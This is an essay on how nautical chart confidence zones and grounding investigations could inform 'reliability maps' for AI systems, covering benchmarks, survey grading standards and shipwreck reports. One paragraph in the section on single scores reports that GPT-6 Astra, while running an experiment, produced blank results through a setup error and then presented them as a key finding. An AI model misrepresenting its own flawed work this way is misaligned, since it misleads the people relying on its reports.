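# Showing where an AI system is reliable: lessons from the confidence zones on nautical charts

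## What chart confidence zones are, and why an AI system might need them

A nautical chart is a map of the sea for navigators. It shows coastlines, buoys, wrecks, rocks and, most importantly, the depth of the water, using numbers and contour lines. A confidence zone (ZOC, for "zone of confidence") is an area of a chart whose depth data all carry the same quality grade. The grade reflects the quality of the seabed survey, so navigators can use it to judge how far to trust the depths there.

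People who rely on AI systems have a similar need. A system can do excellent work on one kind of input and poor work on another, and there are always kinds that nobody has tried. Developers could mark these differences in the documents they publish with a system, much as hydrographic offices (the national bodies that survey the sea and issue charts) mark how reliable each area of a chart is. The offices have done this since the 1990s, and accident investigators and researchers have learned something about how navigators use the marks or fail to use them.

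### One chart, many surveys

Hydro International's *ECDIS*, a trade-magazine article, describes a chart as an assumed model of the seafloor that takes judgment to compile and is difficult to verify. A single chart usually combines surveys that differ in age and quality, partly because the technology changed between them and partly because hydrographic offices survey the major shipping routes first. The depths in a busy channel may come from a recent sonar survey that covered the whole bottom. Those in the bay beside it may come from a crew in a rowing boat who measured depth by lowering a lead weight on a marked line, a method that missed any rock between two drops.

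Most large ships now navigate by electronic navigational chart (ENC), the official digital chart that a national hydrographic office issues. The crew views it on an ECDIS, an approved shipboard computer that also plots the ship's position and checks planned routes for dangers. These digital charts still rely on surveys of uneven quality. The International Hydrographic Organization (IHO), which sets the standards for charts, acknowledges in its announcement *New guide on accuracy of depth information in Electronic Navigational Charts* (2020) that some charts still depend on surveys more than 100 years old. In the best areas an obstacle lies within about 5 metres of its charted position, and in the worst it may be more than 500 metres away. The margin of error for depth ranges from half a metre to over 7 metres. Only 5% of the world's coastal waters have depth information of the highest accuracy.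 Satellite images have helped offices correct the positions of islands and reefs that show above the water, but they are unlikely to show anything a few metres below the surface.

These margins matter because navigators use charted depths to work out under-keel clearance, the depth of water between the bottom of the ship and the seabed. They subtract the ship's draught, the vertical distance from the waterline to the lowest point of the hull, from the depth of the water. A ship with a draught of 10 metres, over a charted depth of 12, has 2 metres of clearance (leaving aside tide, waves and the tendency of a moving ship to sit lower in shallow water). The chart shows the same "12", in the same type, whether the depth is accurate to within half a metre or only to within 7 metres. In the first case, the ship has at least 1.5 metres of clearance. In the second, there may be only 5 metres of water,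 and the ship would run aground before reaching that spot.

An earlier remedy for this was the source diagram, a small inset on paper charts that showed when and how surveyors had covered each part of the chart. Admiralty (2023), the publishing brand of the UK Hydrographic Office, explains that mariners had to work out from the diagram how much confidence the depths deserved. This took some knowledge of surveying. With confidence zones, the office makes that judgment for them. It checks each area's data against minimum criteria for position accuracy, depth accuracy and seafloor coverage, then assigns a CATZOC grade from A1 (the best) to D, or U for unassessed areas. Mariners can then allow more clearance where the grade is lower.

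This works only if the mariner sees the grade. On an ECDIS, the zones are an optional display layer. The IHO notes that some crews turn it off, both when planning a route and when sailing it, because the symbols clutter the screen.

### Terms for AI systems

Describing where an AI system is reliable requires an equivalent to an area of sea on a chart. An input region is a describable set of inputs to an AI system, such as German contracts of more than 100 pages. Competence is how often the system gives acceptable results on inputs from a given region. Somebody has to decide what counts as acceptable and how to divide up the inputs. The second decision is easier for hydrographers because every place at sea has a latitude and longitude, which a ship's receiver reports continuously, while contracts have no coordinates. A region is useful only if a person can tell whether a particular contract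 falls inside it before giving the contract to the system.

Most of what the public knows about AI systems' competence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. The results appear in three kinds of document. A model card, a format that dates from the late 2010s, is a short summary of a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is the long report on capability and safety tests that an AI laboratory publishes with a major model. An evaluation report describes one set of tests, how the testers ran them and what they found, and may come from the developer or an outsider.

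### What a single score leaves out

The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, for comparing models over time. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index. That month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) described a test in which Epoch gave these two and four other models tasks from its own daily work and graded the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. None of the six met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. The index alone would have given an employer with similar work little basis for choosing between the two.

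*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explained how the percentages are calculated in October, after a first round with slightly older models. For each task, the researchers listed the points on which Epoch would judge a human employee's work, and a model's score is the share of those points that its output met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The leaders of that round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. The researchers warn against reading this as two-thirds of the way to automation, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece if a person had submitted it. The result also depends on the standard used. In the November round, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor at analysing a data centre, but not the level it expects of staff.

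For someone deciding what to delegate, knowing which tasks the models scored well on is more useful than knowing their average score. In the October round, the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended work that called for judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it capped the length of other models' answers so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented the blanks as a key finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on its first attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. But when asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style, with plenty of examples to follow, the same model made a cluttered one with far too much information. The two tasks fall in neighbouring input regions, and most people would probably have guessed that a model good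 at one would be good at the other.

This evidence is limited. The October round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and all came from a single employer, whose staff wrote both the tasks and the grading points. There is little reason to expect the same 17-point gap in a law firm, but similar reversals appear elsewhere. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering benchmarks alone. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked the later GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 domains, and in the same headline called it bad at software engineering.

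Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about using AI, calls the uneven ability of AI systems "jagged". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he judges that the newest models often work at the level of a human expert but still fall well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He adds that these gaps are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. That is a problem for anyone who wants to list them in a model card, because users can't avoid a weak area unless it can be described.

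The arithmetic of averages explains why a single score cannot do this job. Suppose a test draws a share w₁ of its tasks from one region, w₂ from a second and so on, and the system's competence in those regions is c₁, c₂ and so on. The expected overall score is

w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ.

If a test is half short letters and half long contracts, a system that handles 90% of the letters and 40% of the contracts acceptably will score 65%, and so will a system that handles 65% of each. The difference matters a great deal to a firm that deals only in long contracts. Epoch's index involves more than a plain average, but a reader still cannot use it to work out how a system performs in each region.

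The formula also gives zero weight to any region the test leaves out, so competence there could be anything from 0 to 100% without changing the score. Some good benchmarks omit regions by design. Kan and colleagues left out government and real estate because they wanted to track the domains where they expect the most advanced models to matter most. That choice is sensible for their purpose, but it means an estate agent can't learn from the overall ranking how well a model handles leases and valuations, however precise the ranking is.

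### Good, poor and untested

For any input region, a developer may therefore have found that the system does well, found that it does badly, or tested it too little, or not at all, to tell. The last case is called "unassessed", which is different from "tested and found poor". A user who knows that a system mishandles long German contracts should not use it for them, or should have someone check every result. But if the user knows only that nobody has tested the system on such contracts, they have a reason to run a trial, which may go well.

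Mixing these up can lead readers to trust a system too much or too little. If a model card lists a few known weaknesses and nothing else, a reader may assume the system is reliable everywhere else, as a ship's passenger might assume that blank water on a chart is safe. An anxious reader may assume the opposite and give up a system that would have worked well.

Charts show both the depth at each place and the grade of the survey behind it. The grade does not depend on whether the water is deep. A thoroughly surveyed bay can be full of rocks, in which case the navigator knows exactly where not to go. Rogier Broekman, a Dutch naval hydrographer who led the working group behind the IHO guide, similarly defines data quality as good when the user is well informed about how good the data are, even if the data themselves are not good.

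A reliability map would do the same for an AI system. It is a document that grades each input region by how thoroughly testers examined the system there and, separately, by how often the system failed. The two grades have to stay separate because a failure rate based on only a few tests can make a system look more reliable than it is. For example, a system that fails on one contract in three will still have a perfect record after three contracts about 30% of the time.

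Nobody appears to have published a scheme that applies chart grades to AI systems, although some obscure proposal may exist. The closest idea in the IHO guide's announcement is a call for machine-readable quality grades that autonomous ships can use, but those grades would rate the seabed data rather than the ships' computers. The case for reliability maps is therefore an inference from two literatures that developed separately, and it could fail for several reasons. Navigators may not use the zones much, what they do with a chart may not resemble what an office worker does with a model card, or the inputs to an AI system may not divide into regions stable enough to grade.

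### Kinds of evidence

Different evidence bears on each of these doubts. The investigation of a grounding can establish which chart the ship's officers had, what grade the zone carried and whether anyone looked at it, but not how often navigators go wrong, because investigators don't examine the ships that passed safely. Questionnaires reach hundreds of people and are a fair way to find out whether mariners understand a symbol or AI users read the documentation. They are a worse guide to what the same people do in practice, such as when approaching a harbour at night. Establishing cause and effect requires an experiment in which researchers give comparable groups different displays, or different descriptions of a system, and compare the decisions that follow, though the task is usually artificial and little is at stake.

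Published model cards and the rules that govern them show what developers disclose and what they must disclose. Measurement studies test whether anyone could draw an accurate reliability map. In these studies, researchers look for the regions where a model fails, then check whether the failures recur on new inputs. Statistical theory determines how many test cases a tester needs in a region to support a claim about the model's competence there.

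## How hydrographic offices grade survey data

The source diagram on a British paper chart divides the water into areas and gives the year of each area's survey, who conducted it, its scale and sometimes its method, according to IHO's *Summary Report on a Survey by the Data Quality Working Group* (2012). A navigator planning to cross an area surveyed in 1936 needed to know what a survey at that time could have missed and how much extra depth to allow for it.

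An ECDIS checks a planned route against objects in the chart data, each with coordinates and properties that a program can read. It cannot check the route against a drawing in the corner of the sheet. Typing the drawing's contents into the file would not help much either, because a survey date does not show how large the error could be. According to Hydro International's *Safe Navigation with Uncertain Hydrographic Data*, when the IHO developed S-57, the data standard behind today's ENCs, it required offices to encode survey quality as one composite grade, the CATZOC.

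In the data file, a confidence zone is a polygon, and its grade is a number from 1 (for A1) to 6 (for U). Offices must grade every area that has depth data, with no gaps or overlaps between zones, so software can find exactly one grade for any position in charted water. This rule appears in S-68, the IHO's *Guidelines and Recommendations for Hydrographic Offices for the Allocation of CATZOC/QOBD Values* (2025), which advises offices on how to choose grades.

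### The criteria

| Grade | Position error allowed | Depth error allowed | Search of the seafloor | Typical survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 m + 5% of depth | 0.5 m + 1% of depth | Whole area searched; significant features found and their depths measured | Systematic, with very accurate positioning and a multibeam sonar or mechanical sweep |
| A2 | 20 m | 1 m + 2% of depth | Same as A1 | Systematic, with a modern echo sounder and a sonar or mechanical sweep |
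| B | 50 m | 1 m + 2% of depth | Whole area not searched; uncharted hazards not expected but possible | Systematic, with a modern echo sounder but no sonar or sweep |
| C | 500 m | 2 m + 5% of depth | Whole area not searched; depth anomalies may be expected | Low-accuracy survey, or depths that ships recorded in passing |
| D | Worse than C | Worse than C | Whole area not searched; large depth anomalies may be expected | Poor data, or data with too little information to assess |
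| U | – | – | – | Nobody has yet assessed the quality of the data |

(A summary table elsewhere in S-68 gives the A1 position error as 5 m plus 1% of depth. This is a misprint, as the fuller table in its annex and Teledyne CARIS's *Category of zone of confidence in data*, a software maker's reference page on S-57, both show.)

An area must meet every condition in a row to earn the grade, so its weakest aspect determines the grade. The permitted errors apply to the depths shown on the chart, and include any errors introduced when cartographers converted or digitised old material. The IHO sets them at a 95% confidence level, so about one charted depth in 20 could be off by more. For B, C and D, an office may estimate the errors from the type of equipment and its past performance instead of calculating them rigorously.

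A2 and B allow the same depth error, but A2 requires more accurate positions and a search of the whole seafloor. A single-beam echo sounder measures the depth directly under the survey boat, so using it alone produces accurate lines of depths with unexamined strips between them. A multibeam sonar measures a wide band on each pass, and the surveyor can overlap the bands to leave no gaps.

When an office converts a new survey into a grade, it also considers how thoroughly the bottom was searched, not just how accurate the depths are. Surveyors work to a separate IHO standard, S-44, which sorts surveys by strictness into five "orders": Exclusive, Special, 1a, 1b and 2. Orders 1a and 1b require the same accuracy, but 1a requires the surveyor to find any object larger than a 2-metre cube (in water up to 40 m deep), while 1b specifies no object size and requires only 5% coverage of the bottom.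 A 1a survey with full coverage can earn an A1, but a survey that meets only the 1b minimum can earn no more than a B, even if every depth in it is accurate enough for an A1.

Depth also matters, because the two standards combine errors differently. In water d metres deep, the 1a limit on depth error is the square root of 0.5² + (0.013d)², and the A1 limit is 0.5 + 0.01d. Squaring both and cancelling the common terms shows that the survey stays within the A1 limit as long as 0.000069d² is no more than 0.01d, which holds down to about 145 m. In deeper water the same survey is graded A2, but the difference doesn't affect ships on the surface.

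### What a grade is worth in metres

Suppose a ship with a draught of 17 m is due to cross a charted depth of 20 m. Leaving aside tide, waves and the ship's own sinkage, its under-keel clearance is 3 m. The table turns the grade of the zone into an allowance to subtract:

| Grade | Depth error allowed at 20 m | Clearance left |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 m | 2.3 m |
| A2 or B | 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4 m | 1.6 m |
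| C | 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0 m | None |
| D | More than 3.0 m, with no upper limit | Unknown |

In zone C the ship may therefore have no water under it, even if the survey missed no rocks or wrecks. Because of the position error there, a rock charted 400 m to one side of the route could also be on it.

Even a full search can leave hazards off the chart, because in water shallower than 40 m the criteria count a feature as significant only if it rises more than 2 m above the charted depth. A slightly smaller boulder could legitimately be missing from an A1 chart, and would cut the ship's clearance from 2.3 m to about 0.3 m. In A2, the hull could touch it. This is a worst case, because many modern surveys follow the Special order, which requires surveyors to find objects half that size. The IHO warns that no search can be guaranteed to have found everything.

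### Unassessed, poor and unsurveyed

U is a separate grade with its own code in the data. It means nobody has yet judged the quality of the depths in that zone, so they may be excellent. An office that enters U has no further criteria to check.

The scheme has no letter for water that nobody has surveyed, and offices tend to use D. In 2021 and 2022 the IHO asked 12 national offices how they assign grades, and it summarises their answers in an annex to S-68. The UK uses D for unsurveyed areas, and Denmark has been replacing U with D for its own unsurveyed areas. Seven of the 12 do not list U among the grades they use. D already covers both poor data and data that an office can't assess for lack of information, so a D on a chart may mean a bad survey, a survey with lost paperwork or no survey.

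This may not matter much to a navigator, since it is sensible to keep away or go very slowly in all three cases. It would matter more on a reliability map for an AI system, where a user can easily try out an untested region. A developer borrowing the chart grades would do better to reserve "unassessed" for regions without adequate tests than to merge it with the worst grade, as the offices do.

### What the letter leaves out

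The old source diagram showed survey dates, but CATZOC does not. The IHO considers it a significant limitation that the zones give little information about when a survey took place or whether the seabed is stable. Offices can record the date in another field of the ENC, but they rarely do.

Survey dates matter most where the seabed moves. Sandbanks shift and rivers fill dredged channels with silt, so an accurate survey can become misleading within months. S-68 now recommends that an office lower the grade by one level each time it misses a scheduled resurvey. If the schedule calls for a survey every four years, the grade drops at the start of the fifth year and again at the start of the ninth. In channels that silt up badly, the interval is the dredging cycle, which may be only two or three months. After an earthquake, a typhoon or a serious accident, the office should set the grade to U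 until it resurveys the area.

Few offices worked this way when the IHO asked. Of the 12 offices, only the Netherlands reported lowering grades as time passed. Japan and the UK did regrade areas after disasters, but they used grade D. Japan, for instance, temporarily gave that grade to areas hit by the 2011 tsunami. The answers predate the first edition of S-68, so practice may have improved since.

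The emergency rule is probably the more useful of the two for AI systems. When a developer replaces a model with a new version, every earlier test result becomes doubtful at once, as charted depths do after an earthquake. The right grade would then be the equivalent of U until someone repeats the tests. The tasks people give a system also change gradually, as a seabed does when it silts up, and scheduled retesting would suit that kind of change better.

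Because one letter combines several qualities, a navigator also can't tell from a C which precaution to take. Australia told the IHO that the category is "too wide". It includes careful old surveys whose positions nobody can convert accurately to modern coordinates, as well as depths that passing ships happened to record. Where the chart relies on the old surveys, a navigator should expect the charted dangers to be real but out of place, and give each one a wide berth. Where it relies on depths from passing ships, the greater worry is dangers that are not on the chart.

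### Different offices, different grades

Hydrographic offices don't all award letter grades in the same way, so a grade isn't a fair basis for comparing data from different offices. In 2010, Samuel Harper of the UK Hydrographic Office studied how offices grade their older surveys and found significant variance. The IHO's 2012 report explains that a mariner crossing an ocean may pass through zones with the same grade without knowing that the data differ in quality.

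Older surveys are hard to grade because their records often lack the detail needed to check them against the criteria. Offices instead use rules of thumb about the date and the equipment, and these differ from country to country. By the rules that the 12 offices reported, a survey from 1960 would get a B in Norway, a C in France and a D in Japan. For the ship in the earlier example, a B means 1.6 m of clearance, a C means none, and a D means an unknown amount. The three grades could all be right, since Norwegian surveyors in 1960 may have done better work than Japanese ones or had an easier seabed to measure. But the navigator cannot tell whether the grades differ because of the surveys or because of the grading rules.

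Other national habits add to the confusion:

- Finland treats A1 and A2 as one category.
- Italy uses only D on its small-scale charts, which cover large areas, so the same stretch of water can have a D on one chart and a B on a more detailed one.
- Brazil produced about 80% of its ENCs by digitising paper charts, and has applied the criteria in the table only since 2014.

S-68 is an attempt to make these practices more consistent. For old surveys with incomplete records, it recommends a maximum grade for each method: D for surveys from before a country adopted echo sounders, C for single-beam echo sounders, and B for multibeam sonar in water shallower than 40 m. Some offices would have to lower their grades to comply, including the UK's, which gives a C to lead-line surveys. Most of the advice is optional, however, and the IHO lets each office choose whether to regrade all its charts at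 once, start with the important waters, or regrade each chart when its next edition comes out. The IHO concedes that the last option will take a long time for countries with many charts.

The amount of work helps explain the reluctance. *Improving Hydrographic Information*, published by Hydro International, describes how New Zealand graded the surveys behind 138 of its charts in 2004 and 2005. The national charting authority hired a company called HSA Systems, whose staff began with the index of surveys behind each chart. They retrieved every survey from the archive, along with any reports and records of tides and positioning, and assessed it. They covered the most detailed charts first, so that on the broader ones they only had to assess what remained. In about a year they examined more than 1,792 survey sheets, roughly seven every working day, and drew 1,465 confidence zones. They finished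 five months ahead of schedule.

Software calculated each grade once staff had entered the survey's details, but finding and judging those details took expertise. A qualified surveyor did the initial research, an experienced cartographer advised on how the surveys had been incorporated into the charts, and a more senior surveyor approved every grade so that the same reasoning applied throughout. This arrangement keeps grades consistent within a country but does not ensure consistency between countries.

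The team could grade decades of survey data without taking new soundings because surveyors had recorded how they took their measurements, although the quality of these records varied greatly. To grade past evaluations in this way, an AI developer would need records of which inputs the testers used and how they judged the results. The project was also meant to help New Zealand decide where to survey next. A reliability map could similarly show its makers where they have done little testing.

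### The successor to CATZOC

The IHO has replaced S-57 with a new chart standard, S-101, part of the S-100 family of marine data standards. S-101 grades data by Quality of Bathymetric Data (QoBD), which runs from 1 for the best data to 5 for the worst (Kastrisios and Ware, 2022, *Subjective and Objective Evaluation of Data Quality Visualization Methods on Navigational Charts*). Unassessed data keep their own category, and a new category, "oceanic", covers water deeper than 200 m, where poor depth data pose no danger to ships on the surface.

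Hydro International reported at the time that the IHO's data quality working group had rejected CATZOC altogether for the new standard, after a questionnaire asking mariners what they thought of the grades. In its 2012 principles, the group called for a separate entry for each element of quality and for data that reflect the ageing of a survey. The resulting standard is closer to a compromise. It keeps the composite grade, and IHO's *Quality of Bathymetric Data Temporal Variation* (2024) still lists A1 to U among the permitted values.

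The elements of the grade now have their own entries beside it. IHO's *M_QUAL to QualityOfBathymetricData mapping*, an early plan for converting the old data, has separate fields for:

- the uncertainty of position and of depth;
- whether the survey covered the whole seafloor;
- whether it detected significant features, and of what size;
- whether the surveyors measured the least depth over those features;
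- the dates of the survey.

With these filled in, a navigator could tell Australia's two kinds of C apart. A careful old survey would show a small depth error and a large position error, while the records of passing ships would show no systematic search. But these details may be left out, since S-57 already had fields for position accuracy, depth accuracy and survey dates, and at least the date fields mostly stayed empty.

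S-101 also lets a zone carry more than one grade, each with its own period of validity, so an office could schedule a downgrade in advance. Another field, the "category of temporal variation", records how likely the seabed is to change. IHO's *DQWG Report Paper* (2020) reports that the UK told the working group it was uncomfortable with this addition and raised the case of surveys in remote areas. An office that has surveyed a place only once has little basis for saying how fast it changes.

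The default setting makes this worse, because when an office converts an S-57 chart to S-101, the field reads "unlikely to change" unless someone corrects it. The IHO asks offices to enter the right value as they convert, but until they do, a shifting sandbank will appear in the data as stable ground. The separate grade for unassessed data exists to prevent this kind of confusion. Anyone designing a form for AI test results could easily make the same mistake by counting an empty box as a pass.

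### How far the new charts have spread

The operational version of S-101, Edition 2.0.0, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the list of standards on IHO's *ENC & ECDIS* page, but few charts used it at first. PRIMAR, a Norwegian-based service, distributes official charts for many countries. Its *Newsletter 2-2026* (2026) reported 850 S-101 charts in mid-2026 and 25,508 in the old format, or about one for every 30. South Korea had just become the first country in the service to release its whole collection in S-101. Finland's transport agency, Traficom, planned to publish its first S-101 charts on 17 September, according to Moottori's *Ensimmäiset uusien standardien mukaiset digitaaliset navigointituotteet julkaistaan* (2026). There are other distributors, so the world total is higher, but the proportion is probably similar. The UKHO (2025), the UK's hydrographic office, expected early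 coverage to be limited, with major ports likely to come first.

Equipment is the tighter constraint. Large ships must navigate with a type-approved ECDIS, a model that has passed official tests. IHO's *The S-100 framework is now operational* (2026) noted in March that no approved model on sale could use S-100 data, and none appears to have reached the market by November. The rule does not apply to pleasure craft, port authorities or pilots with their own portable units, so they can already use the new charts. Crews on large ships can use the charts on unapproved systems for testing and familiarisation, away from the main navigation display.

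International rules have permitted S-100 equipment since the start of 2026 and will require it in every new installation from 2029, including replacements on older ships, according to Riviera's *S-100 will unlock the future of ship navigation*. The new systems will still read S-57 charts. Ships that already have an older ECDIS can apparently keep it until it wears out, so CATZOC grades will probably remain in use into the 2030s, as long as offices keep issuing the charts that carry them.

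## What grounding investigations show

Accident reports give some idea of what crews do with these grades. In three of the four groundings described here, the chart's grade gave a more or less clear warning of what went wrong, and the crew took the route anyway. In the fourth, the chart showed a reef in the wrong place. Investigators also named other causes, including poor communication on the bridge and a route reused from a voyage without cargo.

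### A rock 400 metres out of place

On 9 July 2018, the gas carrier Pazifik struck a rock between the Indonesian islands of Komodo and Banda while carrying 18,000 tonnes of ammonia to Australia. No cargo escaped, but the shipyard had to replace about 50 metres of the double bottom, according to The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Grounding Linked to ECDIS*. Germany's Federal Bureau of Maritime Casualty Investigation (BSU) published the official account, *Serious marine casualty*, in 2020.

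The rock lay only 9 metres below the surface, and the chart showed it about 400 metres from its true position. GeoGarage (2020), a blog on charting, traces the data to a 1904 Dutch survey with a stated position accuracy of ±500 metres. That is the limit for grade C, so the error was within what the grade allowed.

The crew had seen the rock on the ECDIS and discounted it. *ENC accuracy and grounding* (Karandinos, 2020) gives two reasons. The display described the rock as "always underwater", which means only that it never shows above the surface, even at low tide. The crew assumed from this description and the surrounding depth of about 100 metres that the rock was no hazard. They also believed the ship would pass at a safe distance, because the ECDIS was checking a corridor of 182 metres (about 0.1 nautical miles) on each side of the route.

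The width of that corridor probably mattered more than the misunderstanding. If the ship was on its planned line when it struck, the charted symbol was about 400 metres to one side, well outside the area the ECDIS checked. In a zone graded C, a check should reach 500 metres beyond anywhere the ship might go. A ship that may stray 182 metres from its line therefore needs a corridor of 682 metres on each side, almost four times as wide as the Pazifik's. In a narrow strait, however, a corridor that wide would include many charted dangers, and a crew that gets constant warnings may stop reading them.

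Offshore Energy's *German gas carrier grounded due to underdeveloped ECDIS* reports that the BSU found no human error and attributed the accident to the ECDIS. The bureau called such systems "systemically not yet fully developed", as quoted in Nautilus Federation's *ECDIS blamed for LNG carrier grounding off Indonesia*. It objected that they displace sailing directions, the books that describe coasts and their dangers in words, without properly replacing them. The sailing directions for these waters did contain a warning, according to GeoGarage, and Karandinos notes that ships had run aground there before.

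This verdict is lenient on the crew. The route came from planning software, but another investigator might have blamed whoever accepted a 182-metre corridor in water with a 500-metre position error. The BSU still has a point about the equipment, because the ECDIS held both the planned route and the grade of the water but its check did not combine them. Users could just as easily miss a grade in an AI system's documentation if the software that accepts their input never checked it.

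### Deeper water on the chart

The Stellar Banner, an ore carrier 328 metres long, left the Ponta da Madeira terminal in northern Brazil on 24 February 2020 with almost 295,000 tonnes of iron ore. That night it hit the bottom just outside the bay. The crew could not pump the water out fast enough, so the next morning the master ran the ship aground in shallower water to keep it from sinking. Its owner later gave it up as a total loss. The Maritime Administrator of the Marshall Islands, where the ship was registered, published the *Stellar Banner Casualty Investigation Report* in 2021.

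The planned route followed a buoyed channel that crosses a sandbar at its seaward end. The second officer worked out the under-keel clearance there, and did use the chart's grade:

| Step | Metres |
|---|---|
| Least charted depth | 18.30 |
| Height of tide | + 5.81 |
| Allowance for waves | − 0.33 |
| Draught, including sinkage at 5 knots and rolling | − 22.17 |
| Clearance | 1.61 |
| Allowance for grade B | − 1.37 |
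| Clearance after the allowance | 0.24 |

The company required a clearance of at least 10% of the draught, or about 2.2 metres. The officers recorded the result as acceptable because ships had measured more than 5 metres of clearance at the same place on earlier voyages. Those measurements were probably right. Contractors had dredged the channel to 23 metres, but neither the ENC nor the paper charts showed this, since nobody had sent the project details to Brazil's hydrographic office. However, the worksheet overestimated high tide at the sandbar by about a metre, because it used the figure for the terminal. This error was nearly as large as the allowance for the grade.

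The missing information made the channel look shallower than the water beside it. At 8.30 pm, when the plan called for a turn to follow the buoys, the master kept straight on. He told the investigators that high tide had passed and that there was deeper water outside the channel. The chart did show deeper water there, but the investigators estimate that the ship would have had about 2.6 metres of clearance at 5 knots in the dredged channel.

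Nobody plotted the new route, and the investigators describe no clearance calculation for it, but their figures are enough to make one. The shallowest charted depth in the gap between the sandbanks was 21 metres, and the tide added about 4. At 10 knots, the ship's bow would have reached about 23 metres below the surface, because a ship sits lower in shallow water the faster it goes. That leaves 2 metres under the bow, which is already less than the company's minimum, and the allowance for grade B reduces it to 0.6 metres. Farther out, the master meant to pass about a mile from a charted 20-metre shoal.

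The channel and the waters offshore were both graded B, although the depths in the channel came from surveys of 1990 to 1999 and those north of latitude 1°46′ south came from surveys of 1970 to 1976. Just after the first alarms, the ship was at 1°44.45′ south, about a mile and a half north of that line, where the investigators confirm that the older surveys applied. Brazil's sailing directions warn that silting causes major changes of depth in the bay, and that ships should leave the marked channels only with local knowledge. The grade has no date and could not convey either point.

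Under advice the IHO issued in 2025, an office would lower the grade of such an area each time it missed a scheduled resurvey. A drop from B to C would have raised the allowance at 21 metres from 1.4 to about 3 metres. A calculation made before the ship left the channel would then have shown it about a metre short of water.

The bridge also had a paper chart with a better warning. The British Admiralty chart showed the edge of the 20-metre shoal as a dashed line, which means the survey data there are inadequate. It also showed the shoal as about 1.6 by 2.3 miles, while the ENC showed a half-mile square with a solid outline. The ship's track passed about a mile from the shoal on the ENC but crossed it on the paper chart. The master was watching the ECDIS and the officer of the watch was plotting positions on paper every 15 minutes, but there is no sign that either compared the two charts.

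The Republic of the Marshall Islands Maritime Administrator lists several causes, including the master's decisions to leave the planned route and pass so close to the shoal on limited information, the unclear depths on the charts, poor teamwork on the bridge, and company procedures that gave officers no guidance on working with a master who was directing the ship himself. It does not list the confidence grade itself as a cause.

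### A route sailed at half the draught

In 2023, the UK-registered bulk carrier Indian Partnership sailed from China to Australia without cargo, on a route that a weather-routeing company had drawn up. Its draught was about 8.9 metres, and the voyage went without incident. The crew reversed the route for the return. The ship now carried 178,000 tonnes of bauxite and had a draught of 18.2 metres.

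Early on 23 April, the bulk carrier *Indian Partnership* approached a 3-mile gap between two charted shoals off the Indonesian island of Misool. A few minutes later it shook and lost speed, and water began to enter the hull. The chart showed about 60 metres of water. In a preliminary assessment, summarised in *Grounding of bulk carrier Indian Partnership*, the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch concluded that the ship had almost certainly struck an uncharted shoal. The UK Hydrographic Office has since added a reported depth of 18.3 metres at that position.

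The southbound voyage provided no evidence about this danger, because at a draught of 8.9 metres the ship could have passed straight over the shoal with more than 9 metres to spare. Its safe arrival showed only that nothing on its track came within 8.9 metres of the surface. Someone who approved an AI system for fifty-page contracts after trying it on five-page ones would likewise be relying on an easier test.

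The echo sounder did not help either. Around the time of the impact, it recorded just over 30 metres under the keel. Adding the draught gives a depth of about 49 metres, roughly 11 metres less than the chart showed. That difference is about twice the depth error that grade C allows there. An alert officer might have suspected from this that the chart was wrong, but there was hardly any time to act. An echo sounder measures the depth below one part of the hull, not ahead of the ship, so where a shoal rises steeply, the reading can look safe until the ship strikes.

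The time to use the grade was during planning. The area was marked C, meaning that depth anomalies may be expected, and the company's safety manual required crews to be cautious in such areas. But the manual, at least as the MAIB summarises it, does not specify what a navigator should do differently. Subtracting the 5 metres of depth error that C allows at this depth would still have left 37 metres of clearance, which would not worry a planner. Taking another route would have been a better precaution. The International Maritime Organization has adopted sea lanes through the archipelago for ships in transit, but they are not compulsory and the ship did not follow them.

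The MAIB found that nobody had reviewed all the relevant chart information and publications for either voyage. The planners had concentrated on making small adjustments to the route on detailed charts and had not used broader charts, where they might have noticed better routes. The MAIB also warns that zooming in beyond a chart's compilation scale can make the data look more accurate than they are.

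### A reef eight miles from its charted place

On 17 January 2013, the US Navy minesweeper USS Guardian ran onto Tubbataha Reef in the Sulu Sea. Two days later, the Navy acknowledged that its digital chart had misplaced the reef (U.S. Pacific Fleet, *USS Guardian Grounding Investigation To Include Faulty Chart Data*, 2013). The chart showed the reef about eight nautical miles (15 km) east-southeast of its true position, according to GMA News' *USS Guardian relied on 'inaccurate' digital maps of Tubbataha*.

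Nextgov's *How a Misplaced Reef on a Digital Chart Helped Destroy a Navy* (2013) traces the error to an attempt to improve the chart, drawing on letters from Letitia Long, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced the Navy's charts. Before 2008, the charts of the area showed several "phantom islands" that did not exist. The agency used commercial satellite images to correct the charts, but one image was labeled with the wrong location, so the reef was charted in the wrong place. In 2011, the agency obtained survey data with the reef's correct position. Staff corrected one part of the digital chart but, because they did not follow the established procedure, left the other part unchanged.

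The Navy's charts used their own military format, so the rule that every S-57 chart must carry CATZOC grades did not apply. A grade would probably not have helped. Chart makers set grades according to how a survey was done, and in this case they did not know that anything had gone wrong. If they had known, they would have corrected the reef's position on the chart.

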